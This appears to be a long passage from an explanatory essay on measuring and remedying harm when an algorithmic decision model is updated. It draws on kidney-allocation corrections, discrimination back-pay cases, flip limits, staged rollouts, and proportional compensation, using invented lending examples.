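Some people could have waited longer even if the average didn't change. Howell reports that total kidney transplants rose from 24,435 in the year to July 2022 to 26,835 in the following year. Suppose extra donors provide 50 more kidneys for other candidates, while the new list order shifts 50 kidneys from them to credited patients. The other candidates receive as many transplants as before, but 50 fewer than they would have received with the extra donors and the old order.

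Candidates compete for the same kidneys, so the earlier assumption of no interference between people fails. A candidate can have a different outcome for every combination of corrections on the list, not just one under each formula. If a hospital may or may not correct the waiting time of each of ten candidates, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations.

An example with three invented patients, Andre, Ben and Carol, shows the difficulty. One kidney becomes available, and it goes to whoever has the most waiting time. Because of the race coefficient, Andre was credited with two years less waiting time and Ben with two and a half years less, while Carol's was unaffected.

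| Whose time the hospital corrects | Andre | Ben | Carol | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 3 years | 3.5 years | 4 years | Carol |
| Andre's | 5 years | 3.5 years | 4 years | Andre |
| Ben's | 3 years | 6 years | 4 years | Ben |
| Andre's and Ben's | 5 years | 6 years | 4 years | Ben |

Andre would have got the kidney if the formula hadn't set him back two years, and the same is true of Ben and his own lost time. But there was only one kidney, and Ben would have got it if nobody had used the coefficient. Both men therefore count as having lost a kidney if we remove the coefficient for one patient at a time, but only Ben does if we remove it for the whole list. The second comparison is better for judging the formula as a whole, because hospitals applied the formula to everyone and because this comparison never counts more lost kidneys than there were. However, it makes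 Andre's claim depend on an error in Ben's file.

Whether the correction leaves Carol worse off depends on the baseline. She misses out on a kidney that she would have received under the uncorrected list, but she is no worse off than if the list had never used the coefficient.

A partial correction can harm some of the people it was meant to help. If the hospital finds Andre's old blood test but not Ben's, Andre gets the kidney that would have gone to Ben after a full correction. Patients without records received no credit and also fell behind those who did.

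On a real waiting list, hospitals can't work out who would have received each kidney. Offers also depend on biological matching, and patients can turn them down. If a different patient had received a kidney in 2017, the actual recipient would have stayed on the list and competed for the next one, and the same is true of every transplant since.

The invented lender would have the same problem if it had money for only 6,000 loans. A randomized holdout would then give misleading results, because both groups would draw on the same money. Suppose one loan goes to an applicant assessed by the old model instead of one assessed by the new model. One group gains a loan and the other loses one, so the difference between them grows by two, even though the total number of loans is unchanged.

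### Dividing the pay for a lost job

American courts deal with the same problem in discrimination cases, when several rejected applicants competed for one job. Under the leading decision, the Supreme Court's *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), once workers have proved a pattern of discrimination, a court holds individual hearings to decide who was a victim. An applicant must show that she applied, and the employer must then prove that it had a lawful reason to reject her. This puts the burden of proof on the party whose unlawful conduct created the uncertainty, an advantage that the refused loan applicant in the previous section did not have.

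Individual hearings may still not show who would have been hired. In *Hameed v. International Association of Bridge, Structural and Ornamental Iron Workers* (Lay, 1980), a federal appeals court considered a St. Louis apprenticeship program that had admitted 22 Black applicants among 397 apprentices. Black people made up 17 percent of all applicants, so the court expected about 67 places to go to them and concluded that discrimination had denied them 45. Any of about 180 rejected Black applicants might have filled those 45 places.

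The number 45 depends on whom the court compared. Earlier in the opinion, the court compared only applicants who had passed the program's scoring system, which gave a shortfall of 21. The larger number fits the court's finding that the scoring system and the high school diploma requirement were themselves discriminatory.

Lay gave the trial court a method for dividing the money. Suppose that in one year 10 Black and 40 white people applied, and white applicants got all 15 places. Black applicants should have had 3 of them. The court would subtract the earnings of three randomly chosen rejected Black applicants from the earnings of three white apprentices, and share the difference among all 10 Black applicants. No one could receive more than the full value of a lost place. Rejected applicants who had since found good jobs should also be encouraged to claim, since their success suggested that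 they might have been the ones admitted.

Ruth Bader Ginsburg (1989), in *Dougherty v. Barry*, explained the reasoning behind such *pro rata* awards. The fire department in Washington, D.C., had unlawfully considered race in two promotions, and the trial court gave eight firefighters full back pay as if each had been promoted. She reasoned that if the court had known which two would have been promoted, those two should have received everything and the others nothing. Since it didn't know, each should receive a fraction of the promotions' value that reflects his chance of promotion.

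The fraction was cruder in practice. Three of the eight had sued too late, so the other five divided the value of the two promotions, and each man's share rose from a quarter to two fifths. But three colleagues missing a deadline can't have raised his real chance of promotion. Other eligible officers hadn't sued. Ginsburg called their effect on the shares a "thornier question" and left it open because the city hadn't raised it.

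The Miami police department is a clearer example because the court knew exactly who had been eligible. *United States of America v. City of Miami* (Marcus, 1999) concerned one lieutenant's job and one sergeant's job that the city had filled unlawfully. Exam results and the city's rules determined who could compete, and the police chief then chose after interviews. The court could identify the 23 candidates for lieutenant and 12 for sergeant who had been passed over, but not the two whom the chief would have picked.

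The trial court had given all 35 the full value of a promotion, at an estimated cost of $9 million. The two jobs together were worth a little over $500,000. Marcus ordered the city to pay each lieutenant candidate one twenty-third of the value of that job and each sergeant candidate one twelfth. From the estimates in the opinion, that comes to about $11,400 for each lieutenant candidate and $21,100 for each sergeant candidate. More than seventy other officers who had scored above the new sergeant on the exam got nothing, because they weren't eligible under the rules and so had no chance of promotion to lose.

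Suppose discrimination deprives a group of 5 posts, each worth $80,000 in lost pay, and 40 equally qualified candidates were eligible. Each candidate would otherwise have had a 5 in 40, or one in eight, chance of getting one of those posts.

| What the court does | Each candidate gets | Employer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone as if they would have been hired | $80,000 | $3.2 million |
| Pays only those who were more likely than not to be hired | $0 | $0 |
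| Divides the pay equally | $10,000 | $400,000 |

Only equal division makes the employer pay for the 5 posts that the group lost. But it gives $10,000 each to 35 people who would not have been hired, and leaves each of the 5 who would have been hired $70,000 short. Better evidence about each candidate's chance of being hired could improve the division. If 10 stronger candidates each had a 30 percent chance and the other 30 each had about 7 percent, the stronger candidates would get $24,000 each and the others about $5,300 each, and the total would stay the same.

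Courts don't always divide the pay. Marcus mentions a case in which two equally qualified teachers competed to keep one job. The court gave the one who lost it full back pay, although her chance of keeping it was only 50 percent.

The Supreme Court later restricted shortcuts in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), rejecting a plan to examine a sample of claims and apply the results to everyone else. The Court called this "Trial by Formula", as National Law Review's *US Supreme Court Rejects Gender Discrimination Class Action Against Wal-Mart* explains. Wal-Mart was entitled to contest each employee's claim to back pay. In the invented case, the employer could use that right to show that 8 of the 40 candidates lacked a required license. It would still owe $400,000, because it had withheld the same 5 posts, so the other 32 candidates would receive $12,500 each.

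## Guarantees about groups and rates of harm

In the Miami police case, the court could calculate what two promotions were worth without knowing who would have received them. Similarly, an operator has at least four ways to limit the harm from a model change without identifying anyone.

| Guarantee | What the operator needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | A randomized holdout, a list of groups and a margin | No listed group is worse off on average by more than the margin |
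| Ceiling on harm | A randomized holdout, features that predict outcomes, and a maximum share | The change harms no more than that share of people |
| Flip limit | Stored applications and working copies of both models | No more than a set share of people lose a favorable decision |
| Staged rollout | Both models running, random assignment and a stopping rule | A seriously harmful change will probably stop before it reaches most people |

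### Checking each group's average

Suppose the lender promises that no group of applicants will be worse off by more than two percentage points. It runs a randomized holdout in each group and calculates the largest loss consistent with the data at 95 percent confidence. If that loss is below two points, the group passes. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority test*.

A group with very little data will rarely show a statistically significant loss, so it would seem safe if we only looked for one. The same group fails a non-inferiority test because the data can't rule out a large loss.

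The amount of data needed depends on the margin and on the share p who do well under the old model:

people on each model = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ margin².

The 1.645 sets a 5 percent limit on the chance of passing a group that is really two points worse off. The 0.842 sets an 80 percent chance of passing a group that the change doesn't affect. If 70 percent do well under the old model, the test needs 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 6.18 ÷ 0.0004, or about 6,500, people on each model in every group.

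| Loss to rule out | People needed on each model, per group |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 26,000 |
| 2 points | 6,500 |
| 5 points | 1,040 |
| 10 points | 260 |

The lender's 10,000 applicants are too few to rule out a two-point loss even if it treats them all as one group. If 400 of them are self-employed and under thirty, the lender can reliably rule out only losses of about 11 points or more for that group. The lender will be tempted to widen the margin for small groups or merge them with larger ones, but either choice weakens the promise to people in those small groups.

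Requiring a change to pass a test in every group also blocks harmless changes. If a change that affects nobody has an 80 percent chance of passing in each of ten separate groups, it passes in all ten only about 11 percent of the time. Raising the chance of passing in all ten to 80 percent takes about 14,000 people on each model in every group.

When software alone makes the decision, the lender can again use replay to leave out everyone whose decision stays the same. If the new model changes 9 percent of the decisions in a group, a two-point loss for the whole group means a 22-point loss among the people whose decisions change. The lender can rule out a loss that large with about 53 of those people on each model.

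By the same arithmetic, a two-point guarantee can miss harm concentrated in part of a group. Suppose 4,000 of the lender's applicants have no savings, including the 200 whom only the old model approves. Refusing those 200 leads to 50 fewer good outcomes among them. This lowers the rate for all 4,000 by only 1.25 points, which is within the margin. The lender should therefore test the people with adverse flips as a separate group.

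Repeated updates can also weaken the guarantee. If the lender compares each version only with the one before, five updates could each leave a group 1.9 points worse off, for a total of 9.5 points. Comparing every version with the same original model prevents this, provided the lender keeps that model running.

### A ceiling on the number of people harmed

An operator can limit the losses that an average can hide by using the bounds explained earlier to calculate the highest number of people the change could have harmed, and releasing the change only if that number is below a ceiling.

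Once the lender took savings into account, at most 110 of its 400 adverse flips could have caused harm. Suppose that 80 percent of the 500 newly approved applicants avoid hardship with a loan and 75 percent would avoid it without one. Loans can harm at most the 100 who suffer hardship with them. In total, the change harms at most 210 people, or 2.1 percent of applicants, so it passes a 3 percent ceiling and fails a 2 percent one. With a real holdout, the lender would also have to allow for sampling error.

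The ceiling works badly when a change might affect everyone and outcomes are hard to predict. In an example from Kallus, half of the users who see the old version of a website click on something, and so do half of those who see the new version. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped half of all users from clicking and led the other half to start. These figures alone can't show that a change meets a 5 percent ceiling, even if the new version is an exact copy of the old one.

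The operator might get under the ceiling by making assumptions. If the lender assumes that people who do well under one model tend to do well under the other, its maximum falls from 210 to 159, and the change meets the 2 percent ceiling. The holdout can't test this assumption, so whoever sets the ceiling should also specify which assumptions the operator may use. Kallus also warns that the result applies only to the population studied, so the ceiling doesn't protect kinds of people the holdout leaves out.

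### A limit on adverse flips

An operator can check a flip limit before releasing the change. The lender runs last month's applications through the new model and counts the adverse flips, which requires neither a holdout nor a year of outcomes. Its 400 adverse flips are 4 percent of all applicants but 6.7 percent of those the old model approved, so the operator has to specify which percentage the limit applies to.

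If software alone decides, the number of people harmed by losing an approval can't exceed the number of adverse flips. But the limit doesn't protect people whom the new model approves for loans they can't repay. It also discourages the lender from correcting mistakes. The lender could eliminate adverse flips by approving anyone whom either model approves. It would then make 6,500 loans, including loans to all 400 people with adverse flips, 80 of whom would default.

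In *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) describe a more selective way to use two models. Their system uses the new model's answer only when the new model is more confident than the old one. Compared with using the new model alone, this can't add negative flips. They prove that it also doesn't reduce accuracy if both models' confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning for instance that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. Real models aren't perfectly calibrated, and an overconfident old model would cause the system to keep rejecting correct answers from the new one.

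*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies a similar limit to a model that answers questions about images. Its system, ReFrain, can withhold the model's answers but not change them. The researchers use held-out images to set the threshold for withholding an answer, so they can control how many correct answers the system withholds.

A flip limit for language models also has to allow for lucky guesses. Suppose two versions know the answers to the same 60 percent of the questions on a four-option test and guess at the rest. Both score 70 percent, but 7.5 percent of the answers go from right to wrong by chance. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) estimate the effect of lucky guesses and subtract it. In this example, their formula would remove only 3 of the 7.5 percentage points.

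In a comparison of almost 30 pairs of models before and after further training, teaching models to follow instructions caused low to moderate losses overall. The losses were larger for questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved considerably. A single limit on losses across a whole test could therefore hide a large loss in one subject.

### Training the new model to agree with the old one

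An operator that exceeds its flip limit can train the new model to imitate the old one. Ordinary training reduces the model's errors on examples with known answers. The operator adds a penalty for differing from the old model:

training loss = error on known answers + weight × distance from the old model's output.

Yan and colleagues gave more weight to examples the old model had got right, a method they call *focal distillation*. They trained the same kind of image-recognition network twice, with different weights for the second network. The first network had an error rate of 30.2 percent.

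| Weight on every image | Extra weight if the old model was right | New model's error rate | Answers that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 31.5% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 5 | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 33.6% | 6.9% |

The best setting cut negative flips by more than 60 percent and raised the error rate by only 0.2 points. But the new network had to imitate the old one on every image, including those the old one got wrong. There was little benefit when it imitated the old network only on the images that network got right.

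Reducing negative flips sacrifices more accuracy when the new model could have been much better than the old one. In another test, Yan and colleagues moved to a larger network with more training data. Focal distillation reduced negative flips from 3.6 to 2.4 percent but raised the error rate from 23.8 to 27.9 percent.

Later methods can avoid much of this tradeoff. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, 2025) studied image classifiers that learn new categories, which tends to make them worse at the old ones. They adjusted training to separate the old categories more clearly, and had the network learn from both the old model and a new one trained without restriction. The new model is important because protecting the old categories too strongly makes the network worse at the new ones. On a standard set of 1,000 categories, negative flips fell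 from 9.2 to 6.1 percent and overall accuracy barely changed.

For language models, Echterhoff and colleagues train a small add-on to the new model. When the model being trained predicts the next token correctly, the method keeps it close to the new version, and otherwise moves it toward the old one. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, the method cut negative flips on a test of everyday reasoning from 10.3 to 6.1 percent and raised accuracy from 72.9 to 79.5 percent. The method didn't help when the old model was weak. Microsoft's Phi 1 solved only 3 percent of school math problems in one test, and applying the method to its successor lowered the successor's accuracy from 30 to 27 percent and barely reduced flips.

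Harmon and colleagues found that *model merging*, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, doesn't reliably prevent the loss of old abilities.

### Preserving unfair decisions

Echterhoff and colleagues warn that their method could transfer the old model's biases to the new one, but they didn't test this. The risk is especially serious in lending, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The new model therefore has no correct answers to train on for those applicants, and a penalty for disagreeing with the old model teaches it to repeat the refusals.

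A flip limit can preserve unfairness even without this kind of training. Suppose the old model approved 4,000 of 5,000 men and 2,000 of 5,000 women, although both groups repay equally well, and the lender has money for only 6,000 loans. To approve 3,000 of each, a new model would have to refuse 1,000 men whom the old model approved, or 10 percent of all applicants. With a 4 percent limit, it could refuse only 400 of them, so it would approve 3,600 men and 2,400 women. Men would keep some of their unfair advantage until the third update. An operator should check whether the old model was fair before promising to stay close to it.

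### Releasing a change in stages

A staged rollout limits how many people a bad change reaches. The lender could proceed in four steps.

1. Before the release, it chooses the outcome it will measure, the dates on which it will check, and the size of loss that will make it stop.
2. It assigns a random 5 percent of applicants to the new model.
3. At each check it compares the two groups. It either stops or moves more applicants to the new model.
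4. It keeps a random share of applicants on the old model until long-term outcomes are available.

Suppose a change lowers the share of good outcomes by five points. If the lender releases it to all 10,000 applicants at once, there will be 500 fewer good outcomes. If the lender stops after a first stage of 500 people, there will be about 25 fewer. But a first stage of that size would detect a five-point loss only about three quarters of the time, and would usually miss a loss of one or two points. Passing the first stage is therefore weak evidence that a change is safe.

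Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If the lender tests for any difference at the 5 percent level at five evenly spaced times, a harmless change has about a 14 percent chance of failing at least once. Testing at about the 1.6 percent level each time lowers that chance to 5 percent, but also makes real harm harder to detect. Since a false alarm only delays a release, the lender may reasonably accept more of them.

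Slow outcomes are a greater problem. Hardship may take a year to appear, and by then the lender could have used the new model on everyone. A lender that checked on the British payday borrowers after only eight weeks would have concluded that the loans were helping, because the harm appeared later. The comparison can also mislead when people on the two models compete for the same places, as kidney patients do.

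### Counting losses or comparing averages

These guarantees cover different things, and researchers disagree about which to use when deciding whether a change should go ahead. Richens and colleagues, Mueller and Pearl, and Kallus count the people harmed. Dawid and Senn, and Sarvet and Stensrud, would decide based on expected outcomes.

The two approaches often agree. For a yes-or-no outcome,

share helped − share harmed = average effect.

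If helping one person makes up for harming another, counting gains and losses gives the same answer as comparing averages. It then doesn't matter that the share of people helped and the share harmed can't be measured separately.

Dawid and Senn argue that the separate shares add nothing useful. If a doctor gives each group of similar patients whichever treatment works better for it on average, more patients recover than under any other rule that uses the same records. When a drug is scarce, the doctor should start with the groups it helps most on average. They find it hard to see how giving up recoveries to avoid harm could be ethical.

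Their argument is strongest against using the number harmed to make the final decision. Kallus mostly intends to use that number to flag changes that may harm many people, so that someone investigates them. An operator can do that and still choose the release with the best average outcome.

### Three treatments that rank in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud raise a further problem with counting. Their invented tuberculosis example, mentioned earlier, has six outcomes, ranked here from worst to best.

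| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Infection that resists strong antibiotics | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3. Infection that resists weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent infection | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Cure with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6. Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help the half of patients whom they cure. They harm the other half, except for any who would have died untreated, who make up at most one sixth of all patients. Strong antibiotics therefore help between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harm the rest.

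Weak antibiotics do as well as strong ones. They help the half of patients who would have developed the most resistant infection, and may also help up to one sixth of all patients by sparing them side effects.

A doctor who switches whenever a treatment helps at least as many people as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. Weak antibiotics leave 5/6 of patients with a resistant infection, which is worse than a latent one. These patients are all worse off than they would be untreated, except those who would have died. Weak antibiotics harm between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients, so the doctor would switch back to no treatment.

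The circle arises because the count ignores the size of each gain and loss, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. Ranking treatments by expected outcome can't produce a circle, because each treatment gets a single score. But someone has to decide how much each outcome is worth, and the ranking depends on those values.

| Values given to outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
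|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Comparing averages avoids the circle, but Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that suitable values can produce any ranking of the three. An operator that prefers to count harm can also avoid the circle by comparing every option with one fixed baseline.

### Giving losses more weight

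One reason to count harm is that a loss may matter more than an equal gain, as "first, do no harm" implies. Sawant and Stensrud describe a rule of this kind by Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang. It gives each loss a weight w of at least 1 and accepts a change if

share helped − w × share harmed ≥ 0.

Strong antibiotics pass this test against no treatment if w is 1 and fail if w is more than 2. For values in between, the result depends on how many of the patients with resistant infections would have died without treatment, which the trial can't measure.

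When losses are given extra weight, the two approaches can disagree even about yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose the lender can release its new model with or without the 500 new approvals. Of those 500 people, 400 avoid hardship if approved and 375 if refused. The holdout establishes the net gain of 25 people, but very different numbers of people helped and harmed could produce that gain.

| | Fewest possible harmed | The two outcomes are unrelated | Most possible harmed |
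|---|---|---|---|
| People helped by approval | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| People harmed by approval | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Net gain | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Score if each loss counts double | 25 | −50 | −75 |

A lender that compares averages approves all 500. A lender that counts losses double should approve them only if the loans harm at most 25 people, and it can't find out whether they do. If it assumes the two outcomes are unrelated, or plans for the worst case, it doesn't approve them.

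Extra weight for losses can also favor whichever model came first. Suppose the outcomes are unrelated and the lender already approves these 500 people. Going back to refusing them would help 75 and harm 100, for a score of −125. The rule would therefore reject the approvals if they were new but keep them if they were already in place, even though the loans help and harm the same people in both cases. Favoring the earlier model may be defensible when people have made plans around its decisions, such as a customer who relies on her credit limit. It is harder to defend for first-time applicants, because they have no loan to lose.

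The bounds on harm are useful even to someone who rejects this way of counting. Shahn and Stensrud (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, point out that the share of people a treatment harms is also the most that a perfect decision-maker could gain over treating everyone. Loans harm at most 100 of the 500 applicants, so a loan officer who knew how each one would fare could produce at most 100 more good outcomes than approving them all. If that maximum were five, hiring officers to review these approvals would hardly be worthwhile.

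Shahn and Stensrud also show how to limit the share of patients whose doctor does at least as well as treating everyone. Applied to the lender, the calculation assumes that applicants don't end up with particular officers because of their circumstances, and that no officer's judgment is worse than refusing everybody. Approving all 500 gives 80 percent good outcomes and refusing them all gives 75 percent. If officers using their own judgment achieve 76 percent overall, then at most

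(76 − 75) ÷ (80 − 75) = 20 percent

of applicants have an officer who does at least as well as approving everyone. The lender would then have good reason to doubt that sending these approvals to its officers would protect the applicants.

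## Notice and remedies that do not require proof of cause

A flip limit or a staged rollout comes too late for applicants the new model has already refused. The lender can't identify which of its 400 adverse flips are the 50 to 110 people harmed by losing an approval, but it can write to a larger group that includes them and offer remedies that don't require proof of harm.

### Whom to notify

| Who gets a notice | What the lender must store | Harmed people it misses | Recipients the change didn't harm | What a recipient can do next |
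|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 applicants | Contact details and the model version used | None | 9,790–9,950 | Ask whether the change affected her |
| The 3,900 refused | Also each decision | Up to 100 people approved for loans that hurt them | 3,790–3,850 | Ask for reconsideration or a replay |
| The 400 adverse flips | Also every input, and a working copy of the old model | The same 100, and anyone whose inputs are incomplete | 290–350 | Show that the change cost her an approval, and ask for reconsideration |

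A letter to all 10,000 needs the fewest records and misses nobody, but the change harmed at most 2 percent of the people who would get it. A letter to the 400 is far more informative, since the change harmed between one in eight and just over one in four of them. However, the lender can send that letter only if it kept everything needed for replay.

A reasonable compromise is to add two sentences to the refusal letters that the lender already sends. These would tell the 3,900 refused applicants that a new version of the model assessed them, and that they can ask what the previous version would have decided. The lender could also tell the 500 newly approved applicants that the previous model would have refused them, before they sign, so that they can still decline the loan.

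British car lenders faced a similar choice on a much larger scale. Courts had found that firms broke the law by not telling customers important facts about the commission that lenders paid to brokers, usually car dealers. The FCA (2026), Britain's financial regulator, dropped a plan for lenders to write to all customers. Lenders now have to contact only people who have complained, may be owed money or are too late to claim. This change and the end of a recorded delivery requirement helped cut the cost of running the compensation scheme by over 40 percent. Customers whom a lender wrongly leaves out can still complain until 31 August 2027, but they have to hear about the scheme some other way.

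### Reconsidering the refusal on its merits

The simplest remedy ignores the model change and asks whether the applicant should get the loan.

1. The lender gives her the specific reasons for the refusal and shows her the data it used.
2. She corrects any errors and adds evidence that the model didn't consider.
3. A person with authority to approve the loan decides again and records what they considered.

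A notice is more useful when it gives specific details. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's draft rules in October 2026, gives the example of a job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information". If she instead learns that her record showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, she can check the record or dispute how the employer applied the requirement. Thornhill also proposes protecting people from avoidable harm during the review. For example, a bank could leave a customer's card limit unchanged until the reviewer decides.

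*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) identifies three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a refusal. None requires knowing what the old model would have done.

The most straightforward is wrong data, if the model would have approved her with the right data.

Another is relevant evidence that the model never saw, such as a signed contract for a better job. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a model that rates a vegan as being at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The model may be right about 95 percent of people and still be wrong about him. Such evidence is difficult to assess because reviewers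 usually have no model that covers it, so the result depends on their judgment.

The third kind is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains twenty such models, and seven would approve the applicant. Whichever answer her data support, at least 35 percent of the models get her case wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues treat this share as a minimum for the chance of a mistake. But that minimum describes the whole set of models, before the lender picks one. After refusing her, the lender can point out that thirteen of the twenty models support the refusal. A split like this is a good reason for a person to review her case, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal automatically.

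Reconsideration works well when the changed model makes decisions about individuals, especially if those people can supply new facts. It works even if the lender has lost the old model, and it also helps people whom both the old and new models wrongly refused. It works badly when the lender has deliberately raised its cutoff, because a reviewer who applies the new cutoff will refuse the applicant again. When places are scarce, a successful review may take a place from someone else.

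### Replay on request

An applicant who wants to know whether the change affected her needs a different procedure.

1. She asks for a replay within a fixed period, say 60 days.
2. The lender runs the old model on her stored application.
3. It tells her both decisions and both version numbers, or explains that missing data leave the old decision undetermined.
4. If the old model would have approved her, the lender either approves the loan or explains why the new answer is better in her case.

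If all 3,900 asked, 400 would learn that they were refused because of the change, and 3,500 would learn that it had made no difference. Most people probably won't ask. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) reports that American consumers file about 8 million credit-report disputes a year, or 4 for every 100 people who use credit. At that rate, the lender would get 156 requests. If the people asking were typical, about 16 would have been refused because of the change, and only two to four would have been harmed by the refusal.

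Applicants who have just been refused have more reason to ask than the average consumer, so the real number may be higher. But a lender that can replay one application can replay all 3,900 with little extra work, so it might as well tell the 400 without waiting for them to ask.

Replay works well for models that always give the same output for the same input, such as credit scores and benefits formulas, if the complete inputs were stored. It also helps after a cutoff changes, when reconsideration may not. If a model samples its answers, the lender can disclose the chance of approval under each version, but not the answer the old version would have given.

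### A proposed right to test the model

Stewart proposes letting people test the system that decided against them. Anyone who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their application. They would see the resulting scores and rankings, but not how the model works internally.

In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old engineer named Maria scores 0.42 in an automated hiring screen that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The difference gives her grounds for an appeal in which the employer must justify it, though it doesn't reverse the decision.

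Huang and Grote also recommend letting the applicant choose a limited number of queries, because a company that chooses which explanation to give can leave out the damaging one. They point out that features may matter only in combination. For example, changing only an applicant's race to white or only her sex to male might not reverse a rejection, even if changing both would. Checking every combination of six yes-or-no features would take 63 queries, more than Stewart's limit. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers could help people choose what to test. In *Am I Being Treated Fairly?*, Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025) propose a way for individuals to check decisions, but acknowledge that even simplified tools may be hard for non-experts to interpret.

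This right wouldn't by itself reveal an adverse flip, because the applicant would test only one model. Stewart would require the company to use the version that made the decision, which for the lender's applicants is the new one. A rule could fill the gap by adding one query that runs the unaltered application through the previous version. The proposal is more useful to someone refused shortly before an update. She could test the version that refused her, and Stewart notes that differences from the current version might support a claim that the earlier one was defective. If the company hadn't kept the earlier version, the presumption would be in her favor.

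To support the proposal, Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in areas such as employment, housing, credit and criminal justice. They came from legal databases, regulators' enforcement actions, academic surveys, journalism and lists kept by advocacy groups. In each case an algorithm had played a material role in a decision against someone, and that person or a representative had formally challenged it. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

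| Access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success rate in finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six claims that failed with full access to evidence were against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. When people had access to evidence, about 93 percent succeeded whether the explanation they were given was detailed, vague or missing.

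Stewart calls these results "diagnostic rather than causal". Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, so many people without evidence never appear in the data. Claimants who get access and find nothing may drop their cases, while defendants may settle when the evidence is damaging. Strong cases may also be more likely both to get access and to win. The figures therefore show where challenges fail, but not how many more would succeed if everyone had access.

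Another reason for caution is that Stewart coded every case alone. In borderline cases, Stewart counted access as partial if the claimants could make specific, testable claims, and as none if their claims stayed general, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case. The 9 percent also rests on only 11 finished cases. If every open case without access succeeded and every open case with access failed, the success rates would be 64 and 72 percent. This is unlikely, but it shows how much the result depends on unfinished cases. The argument for access doesn't need a large effect, however, because it is unfair to expect someone to show that a decision was wrong while denying her the means to check it.

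### Letting people keep the old version

For a tool that someone uses every day, the operator can let her decide whether the change is an improvement.

1. It announces the change and runs both versions for a fixed period.
2. Users can stay on the old version or return to it after trying the new one.
3. Before the period ends, the operator asks people who went back what the new version does worse, and fixes what it can.

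Letting users switch back to the old version suits dictation software, writing assistants and other tools whose results mainly affect the user. A person who finds that the new version transcribes her accent poorly can switch back the same day without proving anything. This works less well when the old version has a security flaw, or when the damage takes months to notice, as it may for a student who prefers a tutoring program that gives away the answers.

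Letting the lender's applicants choose a model makes little sense, because nearly all of them would pick whichever model approved them, and the lender would end up making 6,500 loans. The lender could offer existing card customers a version of this remedy by keeping their old limits for six months, to give them time to change their plans.

An operator also shouldn't measure the effect of a change by comparing people who go back to the old version with those who stay on the new one. Those who go back are likely to be the ones for whom the new version works worst, so the comparison would be misleading. The operator still needs a randomized holdout to measure the effect.

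### Paying people who can't prove a loss

Suppose the lender broke the law by making the change, and each person harmed by a refusal lost $2,000. The total loss among the 400 is then between $100,000 and $220,000. Since no applicant could meet the usual standard of proof, the lender would probably pay nothing.

Proportional compensation instead pays each person their loss multiplied by the probability that the refusal caused it. Among the 160 refused applicants in hardship, that probability is between one third and two thirds for the 150 without savings, and between 0 and 100 percent for the 10 with savings.

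| How the lender pays | Each person gets | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability | $667 without savings, nothing with savings | $100,000 |
| Middle of each range | $1,000 for all 160 people in hardship | $160,000 |
| Highest probability | $1,333 without savings, $2,000 with savings | $220,000 |
| Equal shares for all 400 adverse flips | $400 | $160,000 |
| Equal shares for all 10,000 applicants | $16 | $160,000 |

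When courts divided the pay for lost promotions, they knew how many promotions there had been, but here the total is a range, so someone has to choose a figure within it. The lender must also wait a year to see who suffers hardship, and it will hear about refused applicants' evictions only if the applicants report them.

Proportional payment suits an unlawful or defective change that caused large losses to some members of a group the lender can identify. Equal shares among all 10,000 would be a poor remedy in that case, since $16 is little help to someone who lost her home. Equal shares work better when a change made a service slightly worse for nearly everyone, and they require no evidence about individuals. Anthropic did something similar when it reset every Claude Code subscriber's usage limits.

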